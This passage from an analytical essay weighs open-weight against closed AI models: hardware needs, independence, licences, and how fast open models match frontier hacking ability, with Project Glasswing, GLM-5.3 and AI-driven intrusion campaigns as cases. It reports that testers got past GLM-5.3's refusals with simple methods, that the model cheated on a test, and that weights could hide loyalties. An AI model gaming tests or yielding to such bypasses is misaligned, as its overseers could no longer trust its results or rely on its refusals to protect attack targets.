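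Only a public fund or a windfall clause is designed to give everyone an income. With a jointly held model, users pay the people who contribute computing power. Duties, public models, sealed machines and vetted access may make AI cheaper, safer or more private, but they don't provide an income. Open weights don't either, because everyone else can download the same model.

Public operation, shared proceeds, vetted access and duties on providers all let the operator of a closed model keep its usual controls, provided the duties include an emergency exception. The operator will still miss some misuse. The operator of a sealed machine can refuse requests or shut down the service, but it cannot investigate users. People who hold a model jointly can agree on filters, but no one can reliably switch it off. Open weights have no operator to apply any of these controls.

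Governments could combine some of these options. If people had access to a closed model on sealed machines, a right to notice before being cut off, and a dividend from a public fund, they would have most of the privacy of open weights, some protection against losing access, and an income that open weights don't provide. They still couldn't alter the model freely, which is the benefit of open weights that is hardest to replace.

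Public models, public funds and duties on providers all need a trustworthy state to run the service, pay the dividend or write the rules. Vetted access needs one whenever officials choose the users, as Lutnick did when he restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. A windfall clause needs only courts that will enforce a contract. Sealed machines require less trust in government, because a secret order to record requests would require new software, which users' devices would reject unless it appeared in the public log. A jointly held model needs no help from the state, but even a trustworthy government with good reason to stop it might not be able to.

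Depending on a state does not in itself make people serfs. The yeoman needed the royal courts to protect his title to his land, but those courts were in his own country. Fable's customers in Britain lost access because of an order from Washington, which a British law on notice and appeal could not have overturned.

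## Whether a downloadable model makes its user independent

If a British customer has saved an open model and can run it without help, no order from Washington could take it away. A large hard drive will hold any open model, but very few people own machines that can run the best ones.

### What fits on which machine

A computer has to keep all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. Makers save space by rounding the weights, a step known as quantisation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits (half a byte) each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's description of the model. The memory it needs is therefore

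$$2.8\times10^{12}\times\tfrac{4}{8}\ \text{bytes}=1.4\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 1.4 terabytes. A good gaming graphics card has 24 gigabytes, which could hold at most 48 billion weights of that size. Kimi K3 would fill 59 such cards.

In practice both figures are worse. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, partly because the files also contain scaling factors for the rounded weights. A card also needs room for the program and for intermediate results from the conversation so far. After subtracting these, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that a 24-gigabyte card could run a model of about 27 billion weights. Newer models can be slightly larger. Muse Glimmer has 29.6 billion weights and still fits on such a card, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, because it stores much less for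 each token of the conversation.

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, since the next token may need different weights. A user could keep the weights on a disk and read them as needed, but each token would require reading about 52 gigabytes. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about two hours.

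| Machine | Model that fits | Weights | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card, 16 GB | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 22 billion | About 11 GB at 4 bits |
| Gaming card, 24 GB | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 29.6 billion | 16.8 GB |
| MacBook Pro, 128 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 80.8 GB |
| Two Mac Studios, 512 GB each | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion | 408 GB at 4 bits, 816 GB at 8 |
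| Server with eight Nvidia B300 chips | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB |

DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on a laptop only because a programmer known as antirez rounded most of its weights to about 2 bits, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community post on Hugging Face. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta adapted Muse Spark Open, the version of its flagship model that it published in October, to run on two linked Mac Studios, which a small firm or a keen hobbyist might buy.

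The eight chips in the last row together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3 and some conversations. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, presumably so that many people can use the model at once. Even the eight-chip server costs too much for many teams, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from Vast.ai. Vast.ai rents out such machines, so it has a reason to stress the cost of owning one.

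Running a model at home also takes some skill. Muse Glimmer starts with a single command if the right software is installed, but Meta warns that older versions of that software won't load the files. If a long task runs out of memory space, the user gets no answer and no error message.

### What a home model can do

For ordinary questions, a model run at home is often good enough. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a study that gave a million real chat and reasoning requests to more than 20 models small enough to run on local machines. Judged against frontier models, they successfully answered 88.7 percent. But each request was a single question with no follow-up, so the result is weak evidence about work that takes hours.

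The makers' figures show a bigger gap on longer tasks. Meta reported the scores below for Muse Glimmer, and Moonshot reported the rest, some of which it took from outside testers.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 83.5 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.6 | 58.7 | 60.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 65.9 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
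| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo rating) | 953 | 1686 | 1747 |

The last row is the most relevant to someone who needs AI to earn a living. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a model rated $d$ points below another wins $1/(1+10^{d/400})$ of their comparisons. Kimi K3 would beat Fable 5 about 41 percent of the time, but Muse Glimmer would beat Kimi K3 less than 2 percent of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a rival similar in size to Muse Glimmer, has a rating of 1141 and would beat Kimi K3 only about 4 percent of the time. In professional work last summer, the open model on a server was close to the best closed model, and the open model on a gaming card was far behind both.

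Epoch AI measured the same gap in months. In August 2025 it estimated that models that could run on a single top gaming card, then under $2,500, matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on one broad index and 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch warned that makers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the true lag may be longer.

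Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its list of work on the subject, contained no newer estimate for home hardware in late November 2026. Scores on the GPQA Diamond test allow a rough check. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which was available by May 2026 and fits on a 24-gigabyte card, scores 85.7. The first closed model in Epoch's data to beat that was xAI's Grok 4, in July 2025. The lag of about ten months is within Epoch's range, but this is one test and the best models are now close to its ceiling.

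The open models that a given computer can run have still improved quickly. In the laptop comparison on Hugging Face, the best open model for a 128-gigabyte MacBook scored 10 on an index from Artificial Analysis in May 2024, and the best one two years later scored 47. These scores use version 4.0 of the index and cannot be compared with scores from later versions. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits in a 15-gigabyte file when its weights are rounded, scored 46. The testers ran it at full precision, however, and rounding typically lowers a small model's score by one to three points.

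### Who uses open models and who earns from them

Krikorian reports that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4 percent of the money. The figures come from Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI*. Mozilla makes open-source software and signed the July letter, so it gains from showing that open models are widely used and bring in too little money for that use. Krikorian does not explain how Mozilla measured the work.

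If the figures are right, closed models earn about twelve times as much as open ones for the same amount of work, since $(0.96/0.67)/(0.04/0.33)\approx12$. Price explains much of this gap. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Mert Demirer and colleagues and by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found open models 70 to 90 percent cheaper than closed models of equal ability. Closed models would then cost between three and ten times as much. The rest of the gap could come from customers who save closed models for their most valuable tasks, or from people who run open models themselves and pay nobody.

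Another common figure seems to support the opposite conclusion. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) states that three providers account for roughly 88 percent of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit from fears of market concentration. He took the estimate from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor that would benefit if readers thought companies preferred the leading closed models. The estimate dates from 2025, before the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

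The two figures can both be roughly right because they cover different customers. Large companies often buy directly from a provider. Open models handled more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter and Vercel in August. Developers who use these services have chosen one that makes switching easy, so they are probably more willing than most to try an open model.

Analysts also disagree about how much earlier use of open models was worth. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they consider the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If they are right, revenue shares from before the summer of 2026 understate what open models can earn now.

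OpenRouter and Vercel count only use on rented machines, and download counts are a poor substitute for data on the rest. A company whose servers fetch the same file every time they restart can add thousands of downloads without adding a user. Meta announced nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models in 2024, and PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* repeats Zuckerberg's claim of a billion by March 2025, but Meta was promoting its own product. A year after announcing a billion downloads, it released a flagship model without offering it for download.

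### Dependence on the companies that release models

When Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026, it left Llama's users without an open successor to Llama 4, which was already a year old (CGTN, 2026). For many developers this "landed as a loss", as Osmani put it, because Meta had done more than anyone to make open weights normal. Their copies of Llama 4 still worked, but they had to wait until August for Muse Glimmer and until 15 October for the open version of Muse Spark (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*).

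Anyone who keeps an old model falls behind quickly. In October 2024, the best open model for a large laptop scored 16 on the Artificial Analysis index. Nineteen months later, a free download scored about three times as high. This gap matters far more to a programmer whose competitors have upgraded than to someone who wants help with letters.

Meta's change of plan did limited damage because Llama's users could switch to Qwen, DeepSeek or GLM. But they still depended on some laboratory releasing a good model, and people who rely on free downloads have no contract guaranteeing another release. Many of these laboratories could also stop at the same time. Two proposed explanations for the pause in major Chinese releases in September and October, a shortage of computing power and talks with the Chinese government, would each affect many of them.

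Open models also rely on closed ones. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling the closed Muse Spark. Dean Ball estimates that distillation explains half of how closely Chinese models follow American ones. Even if it explains only a quarter, people who leave the large AI firms for a Chinese open model still depend on those firms for part of its progress.

A user with enough money to build a successor to Kimi K3 would still lack the original model's training data, which NVIDIA lists as undisclosed. Others could continue developing Switzerland's fully open Apertus, but its largest version is a fortieth of Kimi K3's size.

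Licences also create dependence, mainly for people who cannot run a large model themselves. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use the model internally for free. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Meta set the same $20 million threshold for companies that host Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's permissive licences contain no such limit.

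These terms let Moonshot decide which large hosts may sell its model and what they pay. People who run the model on their own suitable server can ignore this, but those who rent access get less price competition than they might expect from an "open" model, and a dispute between Moonshot and a large host could interrupt their service. The licence has no clause that lets Moonshot withdraw permission from existing users, so stricter terms on the next model would not affect copies of this one.

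Distribution is concentrated too. In September 2026 The Next Web reported, in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, that Nvidia, which most AI developers buy chips from, was acquiring the site where they get their models. Nvidia promised to keep the site open, and it has a good reason to, because free models increase demand for its chips. It would have less reason to treat a model well if it ran best on a competitor's chips. This wouldn't affect anyone who already has a copy, and Moonshot also publishes its weights on the Chinese site ModelScope.

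### Does openness leave power where it was?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West wrote the best-known critique of open AI as a route to independence, *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (Nature, 2024). They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend models, but deny that it does much to reduce concentration in the industry. Besides a model, a working AI system requires data, human labour, development software and enormous computing power, and a few companies control most of these. Such companies can gain from openness, because outsiders improve their products for free and talk of openness helps them resist regulation.

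Widder and 22 co-authors returned to the point two years later in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls control over computing, platforms and tools "infrastructural power". One of its examples is PyTorch, software that Meta created and much of the field uses to build models. Whoever runs such a tool influences how everyone else works, even though the tool is free.

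The release of Muse Spark Open offers evidence for both sides. Mint lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where developers can get the weights, so the three largest cloud companies profit from a free model made by another large firm. But Mint also lists seven smaller services that sell access to it, including Groq, Together AI and Nebius. If one of them rejects a customer, the customer can try another, which is impossible when only the maker runs the model.

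Part of the disagreement comes from using two standards. Widder, Whittaker and West ask whether openness changes who controls the industry. A yeoman could be independent even if a few families owned most of the county, so his standard is lower. By that standard, concentration matters to owners of open models only when they need something from the few companies that control the industry, such as new chips or the next model.

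Supporters can also reply that people gain from an option to leave even if they never use it. For Krikorian, what matters about a model is "whether you could leave for a different one." Suppose a customer pays $p$ a month for a closed model. An open one would cost $c$, the closed one is worth $v$ more to the customer, and switching would cost $s$, spread over the months. The customer stays as long as

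$$p \le c + v + s.$$

The open model therefore limits what the closed model's provider can charge, even though no customers switch to it. Suppose $c$ is $1,000, $v$ is $500 and $s$ is $200. The provider can then charge up to $1,700.

But if the closed model improves enough to raise $v$ to $5,000, the limit rises to $6,200. The option is a strong restraint on providers for tasks that an open model does almost as well, but a weak one for tasks that only the newest closed models can do. Providers can also raise $s$. Krikorian accuses the large laboratories of doing this with the software around their models, arguing that such closed products make money by being "expensive to leave."

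There is some evidence that the restraint is real. Björkegren reports that Demirer and colleagues found that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace rose and fell with their relative price and ability, which suggests that customers switch between them. When Meta set a low price for access to the closed Muse Spark, a commenter quoted by Osmani took it as a sign that the big laboratories were "feeling the GLM 5.2 heat", though one comment is weak evidence of Meta's motives. The twelvefold difference in earnings per unit of work suggests that closed providers can still charge a large premium, but customers who pay it when a cheaper model is available presumably think the closed model's quality is worth the price.

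The option is less useful against a sudden cut-off. A company with an open model ready loses $v$ for as long as the closed one is unavailable, while an unprepared company loses the whole service until it switches. Preparation also works better for one company than for all of them. If a government cut off every customer of a large provider on the same evening, as it did with Fable, they would all need chips to run an open model at once, and hosts do not keep that many idle.

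### Individuals, firms and states

An individual with a good gaming graphics card can be independent for everyday purposes. They can run a model at home to draft letters, translate or answer questions about an illness, and nobody else can cut it off, censor it or read the conversations. Such a model is some ten months behind the frontier, but that hardly matters for these tasks. They are not independent in work where they compete with people who use the best models, because a home model loses nearly every comparison with Kimi K3 on professional tasks. They can instead rent access to Kimi K3 from a choice of hosts, which protects them from any one company but gives up the privacy of a home model. People who cannot afford the card or manage the software have only the rented version.

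Firms gain the most independence, because a bank or hospital group can buy a server, employ someone to run it and keep its requests on its own premises. The licence terms for hosts do not apply to internal use. Hugging Face benefited from this independence in July 2026, when closed models refused to help it analyse an attack. A firm with less money can run Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers. All these firms still depend on someone to release the next model, so they should treat a download as equipment that will need replacing. Companies that host models for others are less independent, because once they grow large they need Moonshot's or Meta's consent to sell access to the best ones.

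States can easily afford the hardware for their own ministries, and a saved copy protects them from orders like the one that cut off Fable's users in Britain. But Kostanyan notes that the leading open models are mostly Chinese, and a government that adopts one also accepts choices its developers built into it. Smith and colleagues cite users' reports that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal that officials know about, but researchers cannot yet rule out hidden loyalties in a model's weights.

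Kostanyan recommends that countries develop their own open-weight models, which is also his employer's business. The advice is sound for a country that can keep paying for new models, but few can do so at the frontier. For the rest, open weights are mainly a backup. A government that has saved Kimi K3 and has the chips to run it could get through a month-long dispute with Washington or Beijing almost unharmed. If the dispute lasted two years, people elsewhere might be running better models on their laptops.

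## How much time defenders get before open models catch up

People who rely on downloaded models are months behind the frontier. This delay is a disadvantage for them, but it helps defenders, who can use closed models to see what criminals will soon be able to download. Whether defenders get enough time depends on how fast they can act and how long open models take to catch up.

### Adaptation buffers

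Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards. Toner shares their fear of catastrophic attacks but thinks restrictions can only buy time.

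Toner's reason is that the best models cost more to train each year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class data centre can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. To follow the frontier, governments can watch a few enormous data centres. To deny people a fixed ability, such as help for a novice who wants to attack a power grid, they have to watch more machines every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to check anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

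She would therefore use the buffer to build defences. For computer security, her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into security products before attackers have anything similar, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already argued more broadly for adapting society alongside restricting what models can do.

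A buffer can start before a dangerous capability exists if researchers forecast it. Suppose they forecast a capability in January, a closed model has it in April, defenders get access in May, and an open model matches it in August. The buffer is seven months from the forecast, the release lag is four months from the closed model, and the head start is three months from defenders' access. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer. Modest delays to open releases, which Toner supports, also lengthen it.

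Some people think defenders have a simpler advantage, because they can always use a newer model than attackers do. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases. A newer model can find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the repair, but the hospital still has to install it.

She doesn't promise buffers will be long enough. AI might advance too fast, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that tried to take over.

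### How long open models take to catch up

Three organisations estimated the release lag in 2026. Epoch AI measured it for general ability and later for computer security. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated the lag for GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

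| Organisation | Published | What it measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | September 2026 | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
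| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The basic method is to test an open model, find the first closed model that did equally well, and count the months between their releases.

Epoch AI's May estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous October, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at around three months. General ability is a rough guide to hacking ability, since a model can be good at mathematics and poor at breaking into networks.

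AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February.

AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and the networks have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. Still, the overall lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

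CAISI (2026) scores models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91 percent chance. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is consistent with AISI's result on short tasks.

Chinese laboratories may be further behind than most of these figures suggest, because open models tend to do better on tests whose questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. But private tests can exaggerate the gap. *How far behind are open models* points out that testers who want to keep their questions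 secret may run an open model through an outside host, whose copy may perform worse than the original.

The other reason is that American laboratories use their models internally long before releasing them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic typically take months to release a model, while Z.AI probably takes days. Counting from release dates therefore makes Chinese laboratories look closer to American ones than they are. The months of internal use don't help defenders, because their head start begins only when they get access. American laboratories could lengthen that head start, without delaying anyone's open release, by letting trusted defenders use unreleased models.

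These estimates also describe the past. AISI warned in its July results that it could not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August, after those results.

### Project Glasswing and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). The company described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Through Project Glasswing, it gave trusted defenders access to the model so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's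 analysis of a Chinese model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

On 14 August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. The company made it by training the base model behind GLM-5.2 on longer and more varied tasks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Some of that training was practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

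Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The two models were only two months apart. This is close to the sudden improvement Toner worried about, although it took a well-equipped laboratory to achieve.

Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights after vetted partners had tested the model for about two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had about 140 days with Mythos Preview before the public could download GLM-5.3.

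Most other defenders had far less time, and a small company with its own code got no head start if it couldn't join. Z.AI cited this disparity to justify releasing GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, and promised to audit selected open-source projects. These tools are useful, but they reached most small teams at about the same time as the weights reached attackers.

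Z.AI had also trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, using simple methods that failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tried.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

How much of their head start defenders lost to GLM-5.3 depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic made the most direct comparison, testing it against Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the main figures. Z.AI compared GLM-5.3, its own model, with the newer Mythos 5. Irregular, an AI security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents.

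| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits in 410 attempts (ExploitBench) | Anthropic | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| Full success on 100 internal tasks | Anthropic | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, with credit for partial progress | Z.AI | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | Z.AI | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Multi-stage scenarios completed at least once | Irregular | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) |

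The two models performed about equally well in Anthropic's tests. The differences of six exploits in 410 attempts and two tasks in 100 could easily be chance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about a cheap competitor, but the result also suggests that its own restricted model was unmatched for less than five months.

Z.AI reports a much higher score than Anthropic on the same benchmark because it counted partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI averaged how far the model got on each of 41 tasks, combining what it achieved across three versions of each task.

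The remaining comparisons, which show a clear gap, involve closed models released after Mythos Preview. That explains how Anthropic could find GLM-5.3 nearly level with one of its models while CAISI put it well behind current American systems. Mythos Preview was about three weeks old four months before GLM-5.3's weights were released, so an open model that matches it is about four months behind. The gap is the progress American laboratories have made since April.

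Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is harder to reconcile, because it makes GLM-5.3 equivalent to closed models from before Mythos Preview. Irregular's test also suggests an earlier equivalent. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

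The most likely explanation is that the lag differs between parts of an attack. Z.AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit flaws, which is what Anthropic's tests measure. Irregular's scenarios also require a model to plan a long attack, move between machines and recover from failed attempts. AISI found a similar difference in GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated network. So defenders may have about four months before open models can build the same exploits, and a few more months before those models can carry out a whole attack unaided. Criminals who can do the rest of an attack themselves could use open models as soon as those models can build the exploits.

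All of these tests may overstate how well models find flaws in unfamiliar code. In a separate experiment, Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs the researchers examined. Closed models also use memorized code, so this may not change the lag much.

Memory matters less once a flaw is public. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox fixes to build working exploits before the fixes reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash took about eight hours to build an exploit from public information about two flaws. This required 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

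### What 140 days are worth

Project Glasswing found 10,000 vulnerabilities, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and people install it. In the meantime, attackers with a comparable model can find the same flaw. To judge how much Glasswing achieved, we would need to know what share of those flaws was still unpatched on important machines when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

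A simple calculation shows how widely the answer could vary. Suppose the share of flaws that remain unfixed halves every $h$ days, counting a flaw as fixed only when people have installed the repair. After $t$ days, the unfixed share is

$$u(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The table uses invented values of 60 and 200 days for $h$. The first column of results applies if defenders find every flaw on the first day, and the second applies if they find the flaws at a steady rate over the 140 days.

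| Unfixed share halves every | Still open after 140 days, all found on day one | Still open, found at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20% | 50% |
| 200 days | 62% | 79% |

In the first column, either 2,000 or 6,200 of 10,000 flaws would remain unfixed. The second column is worse because defenders have almost no time to fix flaws they find in the last week. The head start for each flaw begins when someone finds it, so defenders gain a lot by searching early.

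An average also hides how slow some organisations are to fix flaws. Suppose flaws have a half-life of 60 days on half of all machines and 200 days on the other half. If defenders found every flaw on the first day, about 41 percent would still be open after 140 days, and three quarters of those would be on the slow machines. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* made a similar point, saying that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

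Publishing a repair can even help attackers, as the Firefox result shows, because it reveals where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't installed the repair is then at greater risk. In April, Chmura predicted more attacks of this kind, on vulnerabilities that were already known but not yet patched. Developers can reduce the risk by delivering a repair to users as soon as its code is public.

By the same formula, Z.AI's two-week delay cuts the number of open flaws by 15 percent if the unfixed share halves every 60 days, but by only 5 percent if it halves every 200 days. A staged release of this length therefore gives the most help to organisations that already install repairs quickly.

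### When a head start is long enough

In this model, defenders need about 4.3 half-lives to reduce the unfixed share to 5 percent. That takes 260 days at the faster rate and well over two years at the slower one, so a four-month head start is too short in both cases. For four months to be enough, the unfixed share would have to halve about every 28 days.

Halving the time people take to install repairs has the same effect as doubling the head start, since $t/h$ doubles either way. Faster repair is usually more realistic. A government can require its hospitals and power companies to update their systems faster, or pay for the staff to do it, but an American official can't make a Chinese laboratory wait another four months. Lawfare goes further and argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, because trying to keep such models from bad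 actors is "an unwinnable battle." Lawfare is probably right about the long run but too dismissive of delay. If the unfixed share halves every 60 days, two extra months would halve the number of flaws left for attackers.

Defenders will need more than one head start, because better models will find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Suppose a new closed model appears every 120 days and immediately reveals another 10,000 flaws, and an open model matches it 140 days later. If defenders fix flaws at the faster rate, the number still exposed to attack just after each open release levels off at about 2,600. At the slower rate, new flaws arrive before defenders have fixed the previous ones, and the number levels off at about 18,000.

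Defenders would be better off if software began to run out of flaws that models can find. Each wave of newly found flaws would then be smaller, and even slow defenders would eventually catch up. But programmers keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, so defenders also need models to check that code before anyone installs it.

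## Attack and defence in computer security since capable open models arrived

Attackers and defenders search software for the same flaws, and a better model helps both. Defenders who find a flaw first can fix it before attackers use it to break in. Whether open models make people safer therefore depends on which side they help more and on how many people install the fixes.

### Why better models can help either side

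Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides of a conflict become more capable, this can favour attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples was the search for software flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability $p$, independently of the other. Defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they have found and the defenders have missed, which on average number

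$$100\,p\,(1-p).$$

With weak models, say $p=0.2$, attackers have 16 usable flaws. At $p=0.5$ they have 25, the maximum. At $p=0.9$ they find 90 flaws, but defenders have fixed 81 of them, so only 9 are usable.

This assumes that everyone installs every fix. If only a share $s$ of machines get the fixes, the average machine has $100\,p\,(1-sp)$ usable flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Everyone installs the fixes | 70% install them | 50% install them |
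|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 33 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33 | 50 |

At 70 percent, the later stage that favours defenders almost disappears. Even if both sides found every flaw, the average machine would still have 30 that attackers could use, nearly twice as many as when the models were weak. At 50 percent or below, every improvement in the models helps attackers.

Individual machines can also be far from the average. When $p$ is 0.9 and 70 percent of machines get the fixes, a fully patched machine has 9 usable flaws and an unpatched one has 90. Better models therefore protect people who update their systems but leave everyone else more exposed.

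The least realistic assumption is that the two searches are independent. People with similar models probably find many of the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders only if they search first, because they can then fix the flaws that attackers would have found.

### The Cairn and ARTEX campaigns

Attackers began using open models on a large scale in the second half of 2026, mostly through free harnesses (the software around a model). Most known campaigns used Cairn or ARTEX, two of these harnesses.

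Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a group that used Cairn, an open-source AI penetration-testing framework, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. The group broke into or took data from 10 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. The targets included chip makers, defence bodies and human rights groups. At an American teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records.

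Unit 42 thinks one person or a small team did all this, often by typing little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. The flaws were familiar ones, such as weak passwords, faulty login checks and old vulnerabilities with published fixes. Unit 42 believes AI increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. People also did some of the preparation. For one target, someone had already collected network details and shared passwords.

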